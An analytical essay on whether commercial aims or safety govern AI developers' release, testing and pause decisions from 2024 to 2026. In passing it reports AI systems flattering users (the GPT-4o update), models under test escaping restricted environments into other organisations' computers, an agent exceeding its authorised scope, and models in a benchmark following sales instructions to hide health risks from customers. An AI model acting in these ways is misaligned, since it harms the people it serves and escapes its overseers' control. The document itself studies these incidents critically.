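A large developer has more to lose from an accident than a start-up. It has more assets for victims to claim, a more valuable reputation, and existing products that a scandal could damage. Experts in the Delphi study rated general-purpose AI developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to most of the 24 risks, because of lawsuits, reputational damage and regulatory action. But they rated users and the public as even more vulnerable, and gave developers more of the responsibility for prevention.

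*Racing to the Precipice* gives some support to the idea that strength makes developers more careful. When teams know their own capability, the strong ones choose more safety than the weak ones. In Gan's model, too, each lab would take into account a larger share of the loss from a catastrophe if there were fewer labs.

Size encourages caution only when the developer could pay for the harm. A company worth $500 billion has good reason to avoid a $50 billion accident if it expects to be held responsible. But it has no more financial reason to avoid a $5 trillion accident than a $500 billion one, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A large developer also has more to lose by falling behind, particularly if it has borrowed or promised money on the assumption that it will stay ahead. So the objection is strongest for a rich company with a comfortable lead, facing a harm it could afford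 to compensate, and much weaker for companies in a close race towards systems that could cause a catastrophe.

### The race to the top

Competition can also reward developers for safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a responsible developer can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to win staff, customers or good publicity. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Other developers can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

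If talented researchers prefer to work at responsible companies, a company can attract them by waiting to deploy. This challenges the premise that staff and customers leave careful companies. Few people can build frontier models, so losing even a handful could hurt a careless developer.

The evidence for it is thin, though. Amodei runs the company whose strategy he is defending, and he gives no figures and names no practice that spread in this way. Safety frameworks have spread, as one would expect if developers were copying each other. But Zhu found many commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, so developers may also be copying each other when they back away from commitments.

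A race to the top should work best for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can adopt cheaply. A recruit can read a published safety policy but cannot easily judge how well a company protects its model weights. Delay is even harder to spread by example, because a company that copies a rival's three-month pause gives up three months of revenue, while it may lose very little by copying a safety technique.

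Amodei concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits that his strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He now proposes legislation that would include limits on speed, so he evidently does not expect the race to the top to be enough.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, replies that Anthropic encourages others to match its safety practices, but its progress also encourages them to build superintelligence sooner. This could be worthwhile if Anthropic's practices were good enough to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz thinks they are badly inadequate, in which case a world where everyone adopted them would still be in danger, and would reach that danger earlier. He adds that a company can set an example while in second place, as Amodei accepts. He also doubts that recruits always give their real reasons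 for joining, since someone who wants a job at Anthropic has an incentive to praise its values.

The disagreement depends largely on how soon others would have built the same models without Anthropic. If they would have done so almost as quickly, Anthropic set its example while speeding up development only slightly. If its competition brought those models forward by a year or more, the benefits of its safety practices have to outweigh the lost time. Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz estimates how much sooner the models arrived.

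### When cooperation pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat the race as a collective action problem: companies would do better if all were careful, but each may gain by being careless. They identify five things that make cooperation more likely. A company is more willing to be careful if it

- trusts the others to be careful too;
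- gains more when everyone is careful;
- loses less when it is careful and the others are not;
- gains less by being careless while the others are careful;
- expects a worse result if everyone is careless.

Suppose that two companies each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 2 and the careless one gets 12. Each company then gets 2 more by being careless, whatever the other does, so a purely self-interested company would be careless even if it completely trusted the other to be careful.

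Now suppose that customers, staff or courts punish a company that is careless alone, so that its payoff is 9 instead of 12. Being careful is then the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If loyal customers also raise the payoff for being careful alone from 2 to 3, that threshold falls to one-half. Suppose instead that the payoffs for being careful alone and careless alone stay at 2 and 9, but an accident would bring a crackdown on the whole industry, so that being careless together might be worth only 2. Being careful is then the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will be careful.

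In the first version of this example, better information about a rival would change nothing, because a company gains by being careless even when its rival is careful. In the later versions, such information could change what the company does. Outside inspection can therefore help developers cooperate, but only if something else has already made it unprofitable to exploit a careful rival. Mowshowitz reports that such inspection is still incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI promised nearly employee-level access to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within the company, but he says they have not fully provided it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

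## Decisions in which commercial aims appear to have prevailed

Several times since 2024, AI developers appear to have put a launch date, user approval or competitive position ahead of a safety rule or warning. The accounts come from journalists, former staff and sometimes the companies themselves. They cover both individual releases and changes to the rules for all later releases.

### Testing time at OpenAI

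In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework came the next spring with GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the Sun Journal, found that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May 2024, that the company invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began, and that testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week to meet the date.

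OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests told the Post that a week was enough to complete them. In April he and company leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

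If the fallback plan was genuine, bad results would have changed which version OpenAI released, so safety still had some influence. But OpenAI would have launched something in May either way. It set the date for commercial reasons, and that date limited how long anyone could look for problems.

OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine o3, OpenAI's next major model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report, noting that GPT-4 had six months of testing and that people involved said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Another summary, Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), reports that GPT-4's testers had found worrying capabilities only after two months.

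METR tested o3 before its release. In a statement quoted by TechCrunch (*OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's*), METR described its evaluation as relatively short and said it expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well, and OpenAI pointed to automated tests that save time. This reply has some merit. Testers do not have to rediscover what they learned to look for in GPT-4, and a company that releases models more often may change less each time.

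Automating the tests does not resolve the complaint that they were shallow. Testers can find out how dangerous a model could become by training it further on material from specialist fields, such as biology. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Some tests also used unfinished versions of a model, which OpenAI said were almost identical to the final ones.

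The people who spoke to the Financial Times evidently thought OpenAI would have given testers longer if its rivals had been further behind. The six months testers had for GPT-4 support this view, but that is a single comparison. These accounts show that competition shortened the search for dangers. None of them describes a bad test result that OpenAI ignored, so they don't show that the company released a model it knew to be dangerous.

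Short tests have continued. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some outside testers had days instead of weeks before a release, and that they often shared one connection with a cap on requests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that testers have to stay on good terms with developers because developers grant access voluntarily. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as a protection against blind spots. A few days may be enough to check for a known danger, but they leave little time to find an unexpected one.

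### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and described the decision to launch it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In one stage of training, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

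Before the launch, the automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company launched the update because of the users' positive reaction, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts, but would presumably have held it back if the trial users had disliked it. Users' approval therefore seems to have governed the decision. Approval is distinct from revenue, but the two are closely connected for a product with 500 million weekly users, the number OpenAI gave in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

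A manager who trusts trial data over a colleague's hunch is not necessarily choosing money over safety, and the testers' doubts were vague, with some more concerned about tone than about flattery. But the testers had no figures to set against the trial partly because OpenAI had not built a test that could produce them. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a model could pass them all and still be bad for a lonely or angry person.

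OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user data look good. This policy would have stopped the April update if OpenAI had applied it strictly at the time. The quick withdrawal of the update is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because a chatbot that encourages bad decisions is also bad for business.

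### A model without its card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in late March 2025, claiming that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that the card was still missing on 9 April. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports for major new models, and made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at a summit in Seoul.

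Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer when asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, concluded that companies that could not keep even these basic promises were releasing models too quickly. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research product weeks late.

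Google's decision shows that it did not treat publishing the model card as a condition of release. It was unwilling to lose a few weeks of sales and publicity by waiting for the card. But the case is weak evidence of whether the tests could have stopped the launch. A company could run excellent tests, follow their results strictly and still be slow to write them up. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested well and followed the results, because the evidence they needed was in the missing card.

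### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

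OpenAI argues that a rival's careless release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model for a cyberattack, and a rival offers one without safeguards. If OpenAI's model is no better, refusing them achieves little, because all 1,000 can use the rival's. But if an attack succeeds 1% of the time with the rival's model and 3% with OpenAI's, OpenAI's safeguards keep the expected number of successful attacks at 10 instead of 30.

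The argument therefore holds only when a dangerous user could easily use either model. It is weaker for loss of control, since a second poorly protected model is another system that could escape.

The clause's conditions would stop OpenAI from citing lost customers as a reason to relax its safeguards, and from relaxing them secretly. But if the rival had no safeguards, almost any protection would be stronger, so the main constraint would be the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. OpenAI promises to share information showing that its safeguards are stronger than the rival's, but makes no such promise about its estimate of overall risk.

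A rival's carelessness can also influence an ordinary release, because when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. That part of the framework does not require an announcement. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by analysing what the framework permits, as opposed to what it claims.

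Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It changed that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

The same argument about total risk supports this change. A pause does little good if a less careful company is close behind, while a long lead gives Anthropic time to improve its safeguards. In Gan's model, though, even a pause by one company does some good, because its rivals also slow down a little.

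Anthropic's lead over its rivals can now change whether it pauses, which was not true under the old pledge. With the same danger and equally poor safeguards, the policy would still favour a pause if the company were a year ahead, but the company could continue if it were only a month ahead. This doesn't prove that the motive is commercial, because the lead also affects how much good a pause would do. But the pause is now optional in a close race, when the commercial pressure to continue is greatest.

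Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thought the motive was commercial. She called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She also argued that Anthropic's policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as chatbots' everyday errors. Her interpretation fits the incentives, but it is not based on evidence of what Anthropic's managers would have done without competitors. Late in 2026, after dropping the pledge, Anthropic also delayed training its next model, so a weaker written promise does not always mean less caution in practice.

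The strictest rule in OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Nolan (2026) reported that experts thought the models might already have crossed the threshold (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). In August, OpenAI said that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the threshold in cybersecurity, and that the company was rewriting the framework.

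OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level, and in August it paused some of the work on Astra. Both facts lessen the suspicion raised by rewriting a limit just as a model reached it. The delay in writing the safeguards for "Critical" models is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had more than a year to specify them and was still revising the document when it had a model that might need them.

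### Models under sales instructions

Companies that build products on other developers' models also make deployment decisions, such as what instructions to give the model. A shop can instruct its AI assistant to help customers or to sell them the most expensive product. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested how eight models responded when such instructions conflicted with a customer's safety.

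The researchers wrote 32 scenarios about health, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each, the more profitable products could do the customer more harm. They ran every scenario with five sets of instructions, from a neutral set to an extreme one that made revenue the only measure of success and told the model being tested to leave out warnings that might deter the customer. A second AI model played the customer, and a third scored the conversation from 1 (the tested model protected the customer) to 10 (it fully followed the harmful instructions). The researchers counted scores of 7 or more as catastrophic failures.

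For example, Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged the customer from asking a doctor. Gemini 3 Pro told a diabetic that a high-sugar supplement was perfectly safe. The table gives the failure rates under the extreme instructions and the correlation between the severity of the possible harm and the model's compliance. A negative correlation would mean that the model complied less as the possible harm became more serious.

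| Model | Catastrophic failures | Correlation with severity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 0.19 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 0.29 |

No model became significantly more careful when more was at stake, and five (Llama, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok) became significantly less careful.

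Petrova and Burden reran models' decisions with different commercial stakes, which nobody can do with a company's decisions. In the six models with high failure rates, stronger sales instructions changed the outcome, but greater danger to the customer did not make the models hold back. If a shop used one of these models with the extreme sales instructions, the commercial criterion would often govern the advice its customers received.

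The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a profit motive from the models' tendency to obey instructions. The extreme instructions told the models to omit warnings, and the researchers did not try equally forceful instructions that had nothing to do with sales. Models also sometimes failed without any pressure. In one conversation under the neutral instructions, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan to deceive their parents about a trip to Syria.

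Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, which might have favoured Claude's own answers. To check this, the researchers had people score 100 conversations, and their scores agreed closely with the judge's. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also favoured Claude models by similar margins when used as judges. The exact failure rates are less reliable than the large gap between the best and worst models, because the paper reports "over 350" failures in one place and 500 in another.

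The study supports the conclusion that a business can make a model dangerous to its customers with a few sentences of instructions, at least if it chooses a vulnerable model. It doesn't show how many businesses write such instructions, because the researchers invented all the ones they tested.

It also does not show that developers released the weaker models for commercial reasons. Google or xAI might have known about the problem and launched anyway, or might never have tested for it. Claude's result does show that a developer can sell a capable model that resists this kind of pressure, so the failures were not inevitable in a useful commercial product.

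### Leaks, silence and hurried tests

The cases at OpenAI and Google do not show how often commercial aims prevail. Staff rarely tell reporters about safety reviews that went well, and people who resign over safety are more likely than their former colleagues to think it was neglected. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on long-term risks, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was in a good position to know, but the many employees who stayed may have disagreed.

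Some bad decisions also never become public. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from confidentiality agreements so they could warn the public about risks. Outside testers who want access to the next model have a reason to keep complaints quiet. The known cases could therefore make developers look worse or better than they are.

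A hurried test increases the chance of missing a danger, but it does not prove that a model is unsafe. The employees who complained about GPT-4o expected it to pass. If 20 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, a thorough test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones misses two, while a hurried test that catches half misses ten. About 99% of the models that pass the hurried test are still safe, so a company could rush many launches without an accident and conclude that it had been careful enough.

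## Decisions to hold back models on safety grounds

AI developers have also withheld finished models, halted training and delayed starting it, citing safety. These delays should be judged by the same test as the hurried launches, and the most informative are those in which the developer gave something up.

### Two early delays at OpenAI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text convincingly, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in stages and the full model in November. OpenAI did not sell GPT-2, so it lost little revenue by waiting, and the announcement drew wide attention. Since then, critics have accused developers of calling their models dangerous to advertise them.

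In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's open-weight model to allow more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back after publishing them. It released the model in early August, less than a month later. The model was free, so OpenAI lost no direct sales by waiting.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave up more by withholding Claude Mythos, its most capable model in early 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months for safety. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it called it too dangerous for the public. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The Next Web reported that Fable 5 topped every major benchmark.

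Mythos performed too well for weak performance to explain why Anthropic withheld it. Anthropic also released the model once it had protection against the dangers the company had named, as one would expect under a safety criterion. The protection during the wait was imperfect, though. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic's safety announcements, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

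Amodei estimated that the wait probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the company's own estimate, and he published it in October while defending its record. Anthropic still had some of its lead after the delay, because Fable 5 made it the clear leader among publicly available models on release. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to stop waiting in June, because it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing eight days before the release.

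Three days after the release, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Anthropic did not choose this interruption, so it is not evidence of the company's own priorities, but developers learned from it that a release could go wrong expensively.

### Pauses at OpenAI

The pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 followed incidents in which models being tested or trained got out of their restricted environments and reached other organisations' computers.

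On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 3 September it began giving customers access to GPT-6 Astra. To work out how much the pause delayed the launch, outsiders would need to know the launch date OpenAI had originally planned.

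Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also added monitors over the summer that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model. If the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time, the monitors pause the model automatically. Anthropic built a similar system, suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning. Safety experts told Fortune they welcomed the changes but wanted more.

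In September OpenAI went further and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as described earlier. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. This is better evidence than a training pause, because a bad test result stopped the planned release of a working model.

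OpenAI's decision to hold back the successor to GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether safety or profit was the deciding factor. If a business asks an AI agent to reconcile one set of accounts and it starts editing another, the agent is unsafe, but it is also a poor product, and a company that cared only about sales might withhold it too. OpenAI also lost less by holding back the successor because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market.

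### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that it had put off several kinds of work. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describe the main restrictions:

| What Anthropic restricted | When the restriction ends | What continued |
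|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model, due to start in November | January at the earliest, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress | Smaller-scale research |
| General release of some new frontier models | When Anthropic is better at detecting and preventing misuse | Sales of existing models |
| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | Safety and security work |

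Amodei said Anthropic wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. According to Mathur, Anthropic also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its internal systems.

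Customers noticed little change. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that Anthropic's current models remained available. The company had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. The cost of the training delay will fall mainly in 2027, when the next model will come out later than it otherwise would have.

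Six weeks would be almost half of a company's three-month lead, but the delay may postpone the dangers that Amodei is worried about by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated its effect with a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. In that model, a six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic continues its other research in the meantime and pretraining is only one source of progress. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

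The 14-day restriction could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland's model predicts that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that Anthropic keeps applying an experimental rule, possibly for years.

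Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day waiting period hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so the waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference between the 14 days and Amodei's proposal to investors who want new models quickly, and the competition argument also predicts such a difference.

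### The delay in the share prospectus

Anthropic had disclosed the training delay to investors five weeks earlier, on 26 October, in its prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks to potential shareholders. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that Anthropic devoted about 94 pages to risks. In those pages, Anthropic wrote that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month and warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

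Companies can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus, so the disclosure is better evidence of a change in Anthropic's plans than the essay is. The blog's author accepts this, despite distrusting almost everything else about the announcement. Anthropic also told prospective shareholders that the delay might cost them money, which suggests that the disclosure was not simply advertising.

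But the prospectus gives a narrower reason for the delay than the essay does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) and NDTV's report both say the delay was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic has a financial interest in preventing such theft because the weights are among its most valuable property. A thief could sell the model, use it to compete with Anthropic, or remove its safeguards and use it to attack others. Only the last would mainly harm people outside the company.

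Better security serves both commercial and safety criteria. Alignment work is a better sign of a safety criterion if it goes beyond what customers would pay for. Finding out which reason governed the decision would require knowing whether Anthropic would have waited if the security work had been finished in November and only the alignment work had been late.

### Other explanations

The blog's author suspects that Anthropic's warnings are marketing, because he found that each one in 2026 came close to a product launch or financing event. For example, Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development on 12 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

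However, Anthropic has so many such events that almost any date would fit the pattern. The blog lists the Opus launch on 22 September, the prospectus on 26 October, the launches on 9 November and the listing on 19 November. Every day between Amodei's two essays was within 17 days of one of these four events. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay before announcing it publicly. A wish for publicity could explain why Amodei wrote about the delay on 30 November, but it explains the delay itself less well.

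A company short of computing power would lose less money by waiting. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that Anthropic needs enough computing capacity to sell its models' work, and that capacity can be a bottleneck at its current rate of growth. Chips that are not training the next model can serve paying customers, so a delay might even increase revenue for a while. A shortage could also help explain the restricted access to Mythos, because a company that cannot serve a large model to everyone loses less revenue by limiting who can use it.

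The staff moves count against the explanation that Anthropic delayed training to serve more customers. Anthropic took people from its inference team, which works on running trained models, as well as from the teams that train them. A company trying to serve more customers would be unlikely to do that. Anthropic knows how it used the reserved chips between November and January, and that information would be better evidence.

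Technical reasons could also explain the pause. One reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The next model could not have performed badly because it did not exist yet, but small trial runs might have disappointed. If the real cause was technical, Anthropic gave investors a misleading reason in a legal document, which would have been a large risk to take over a few weeks.

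Fear of lawsuits or government action fits more of the evidence. Anthropic had already lost sales of its best models for almost three weeks in June, and its prospectus disclosed that models under test had entered outside computer systems. Even an executive who cared only about revenue might want to avoid a second shutdown. That fear would explain holding back general releases until misuse detection improves. It explains a delay in pretraining less well, since a model that does not exist yet can't break any rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that outsiders cannot easily see.

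The stock market listing gave Anthropic reasons both to be cautious and to show rapid progress. A scandal in the weeks before it could have lowered the share price, while the releases on 9 November provided evidence of progress ten days before trading began. Anthropic publicly committed to delaying the training run until January, although it could have quietly started the run on 20 November if it had wanted only to look careful until the listing. But its interest in the share price continued after trading began. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that holders of up to 303 million restricted securities might be allowed to sell them from 15 December.

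Reputation among researchers may also have mattered. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. A company that recruits people by promising to be careful has a commercial reason to be seen keeping that promise. This could be the race to the top working as Amodei intends.

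A mixture of motives accounts for all of Anthropic's decisions better than any of these explanations does. The company appears to have accepted some loss for safety while choosing measures that barely affected its current sales.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. They closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise alone does not show that investors reward restraint.

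But funds that track MSCI's global stock indexes also had to buy the shares that day, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to those indexes after the close. The shares had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day, before the essay came out. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese market report, lists further causes. Several brokers had just recommended the shares, with price targets of up to $135, and bargain hunters had bought when the price fell below the $83 at which Anthropic first sold them. The report also partly credits Amodei's safety plans with reassuring investors.

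Anyone who had read the prospectus also already knew about the training delay. Investors might have disliked it in October, when they could not yet trade the shares, and taken it into account when they decided what to pay in November. The new information on 30 November was the expected end date, the alignment reason for the delay and the other restrictions.

A few days later the shares made another large move without a safety announcement. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that on 3 December Nasdaq said Anthropic would join its Nasdaq 100 index, and the shares closed 8.3% higher, at $121.04. They had traded as low as $73.85 on 25 November. With swings of that size, nobody can isolate the effect of a six-week delay. Joining the index does not guarantee a rise either, as SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined it, according to The Standard's *Anthropic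 secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

The stock price is evidence against the strong claim by Rosenbacke and colleagues that investors will not let AI companies slow down. Investors bought record amounts of stock in a company that had warned them of a delay, and they did not abandon it when its chief executive repeated the warning. They might react differently to a delay of six months, or to one that stopped the company from selling its current models.

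### What rivals did

Google kept releasing models, launching four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. Google claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. These launches suggest that the delay cost Anthropic more revenue, because customers had strong alternatives. They do not show how Google responded to the delay, since it must have trained those models before Amodei published his essay.

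Companies also postpone models for reasons unrelated to safety. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 and moved on to Gemini 4, and a company has little to gain by launching a model shortly before a better one. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed a delay to safety and security, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so it suited his argument to present Meta as able to restrain itself. It is unclear from his statement whether Meta also needed the time to improve the model's performance.

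A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, as described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. The UA.News post objects that the statement sets no numerical threshold or timetable and names nobody to enforce it. OpenAI has not yet had to give anything up to keep this promise, so it is much weaker evidence that safety governs the company's decisions than the release it cancelled in September.

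### Checking a delay from outside

As the blog points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original plan to start pretraining in November. Nobody outside will see the run begin either, and the company itself decides when its security and alignment are good enough. If it starts in January, it could be because it met its new standard or because of commercial pressure, and its announcement could be the same in either case.

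In June, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," it wrote, as quoted by Quartz (2026). Anthropic was discussing how to persuade rivals to pause, but members of the public would have the same difficulty checking whether Anthropic had paused.

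An outright lie in the announcement is unlikely, because more than 100 employees know whether they really changed jobs and many others would notice a large training run. Another LessWrong commenter expected that someone would speak out if Anthropic used the announcement as cover to continue training. An exaggeration would be harder to detect, such as attributing a four-week delay to safety when the run would have slipped by that much anyway.

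Embedded evaluators could check much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls them the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator could read the planning documents to find the original start date and when it was changed. Records from the computing clusters would show whether a large run took place between November and January and, if not, what the chips were used for.

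The 14-day restriction would need closer attention because Anthropic exempts safety research, and the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. A better way to make a model follow instructions, for example, does both. If Anthropic's own managers decide which projects count as safety research, they can relax the restriction without breaking it. An evaluator could inspect a log of every task given to the new model during the 14 days and challenge individual exemptions. According to the blog, Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge such cases but does not promise that anyone will check the waiting period or publish a log.

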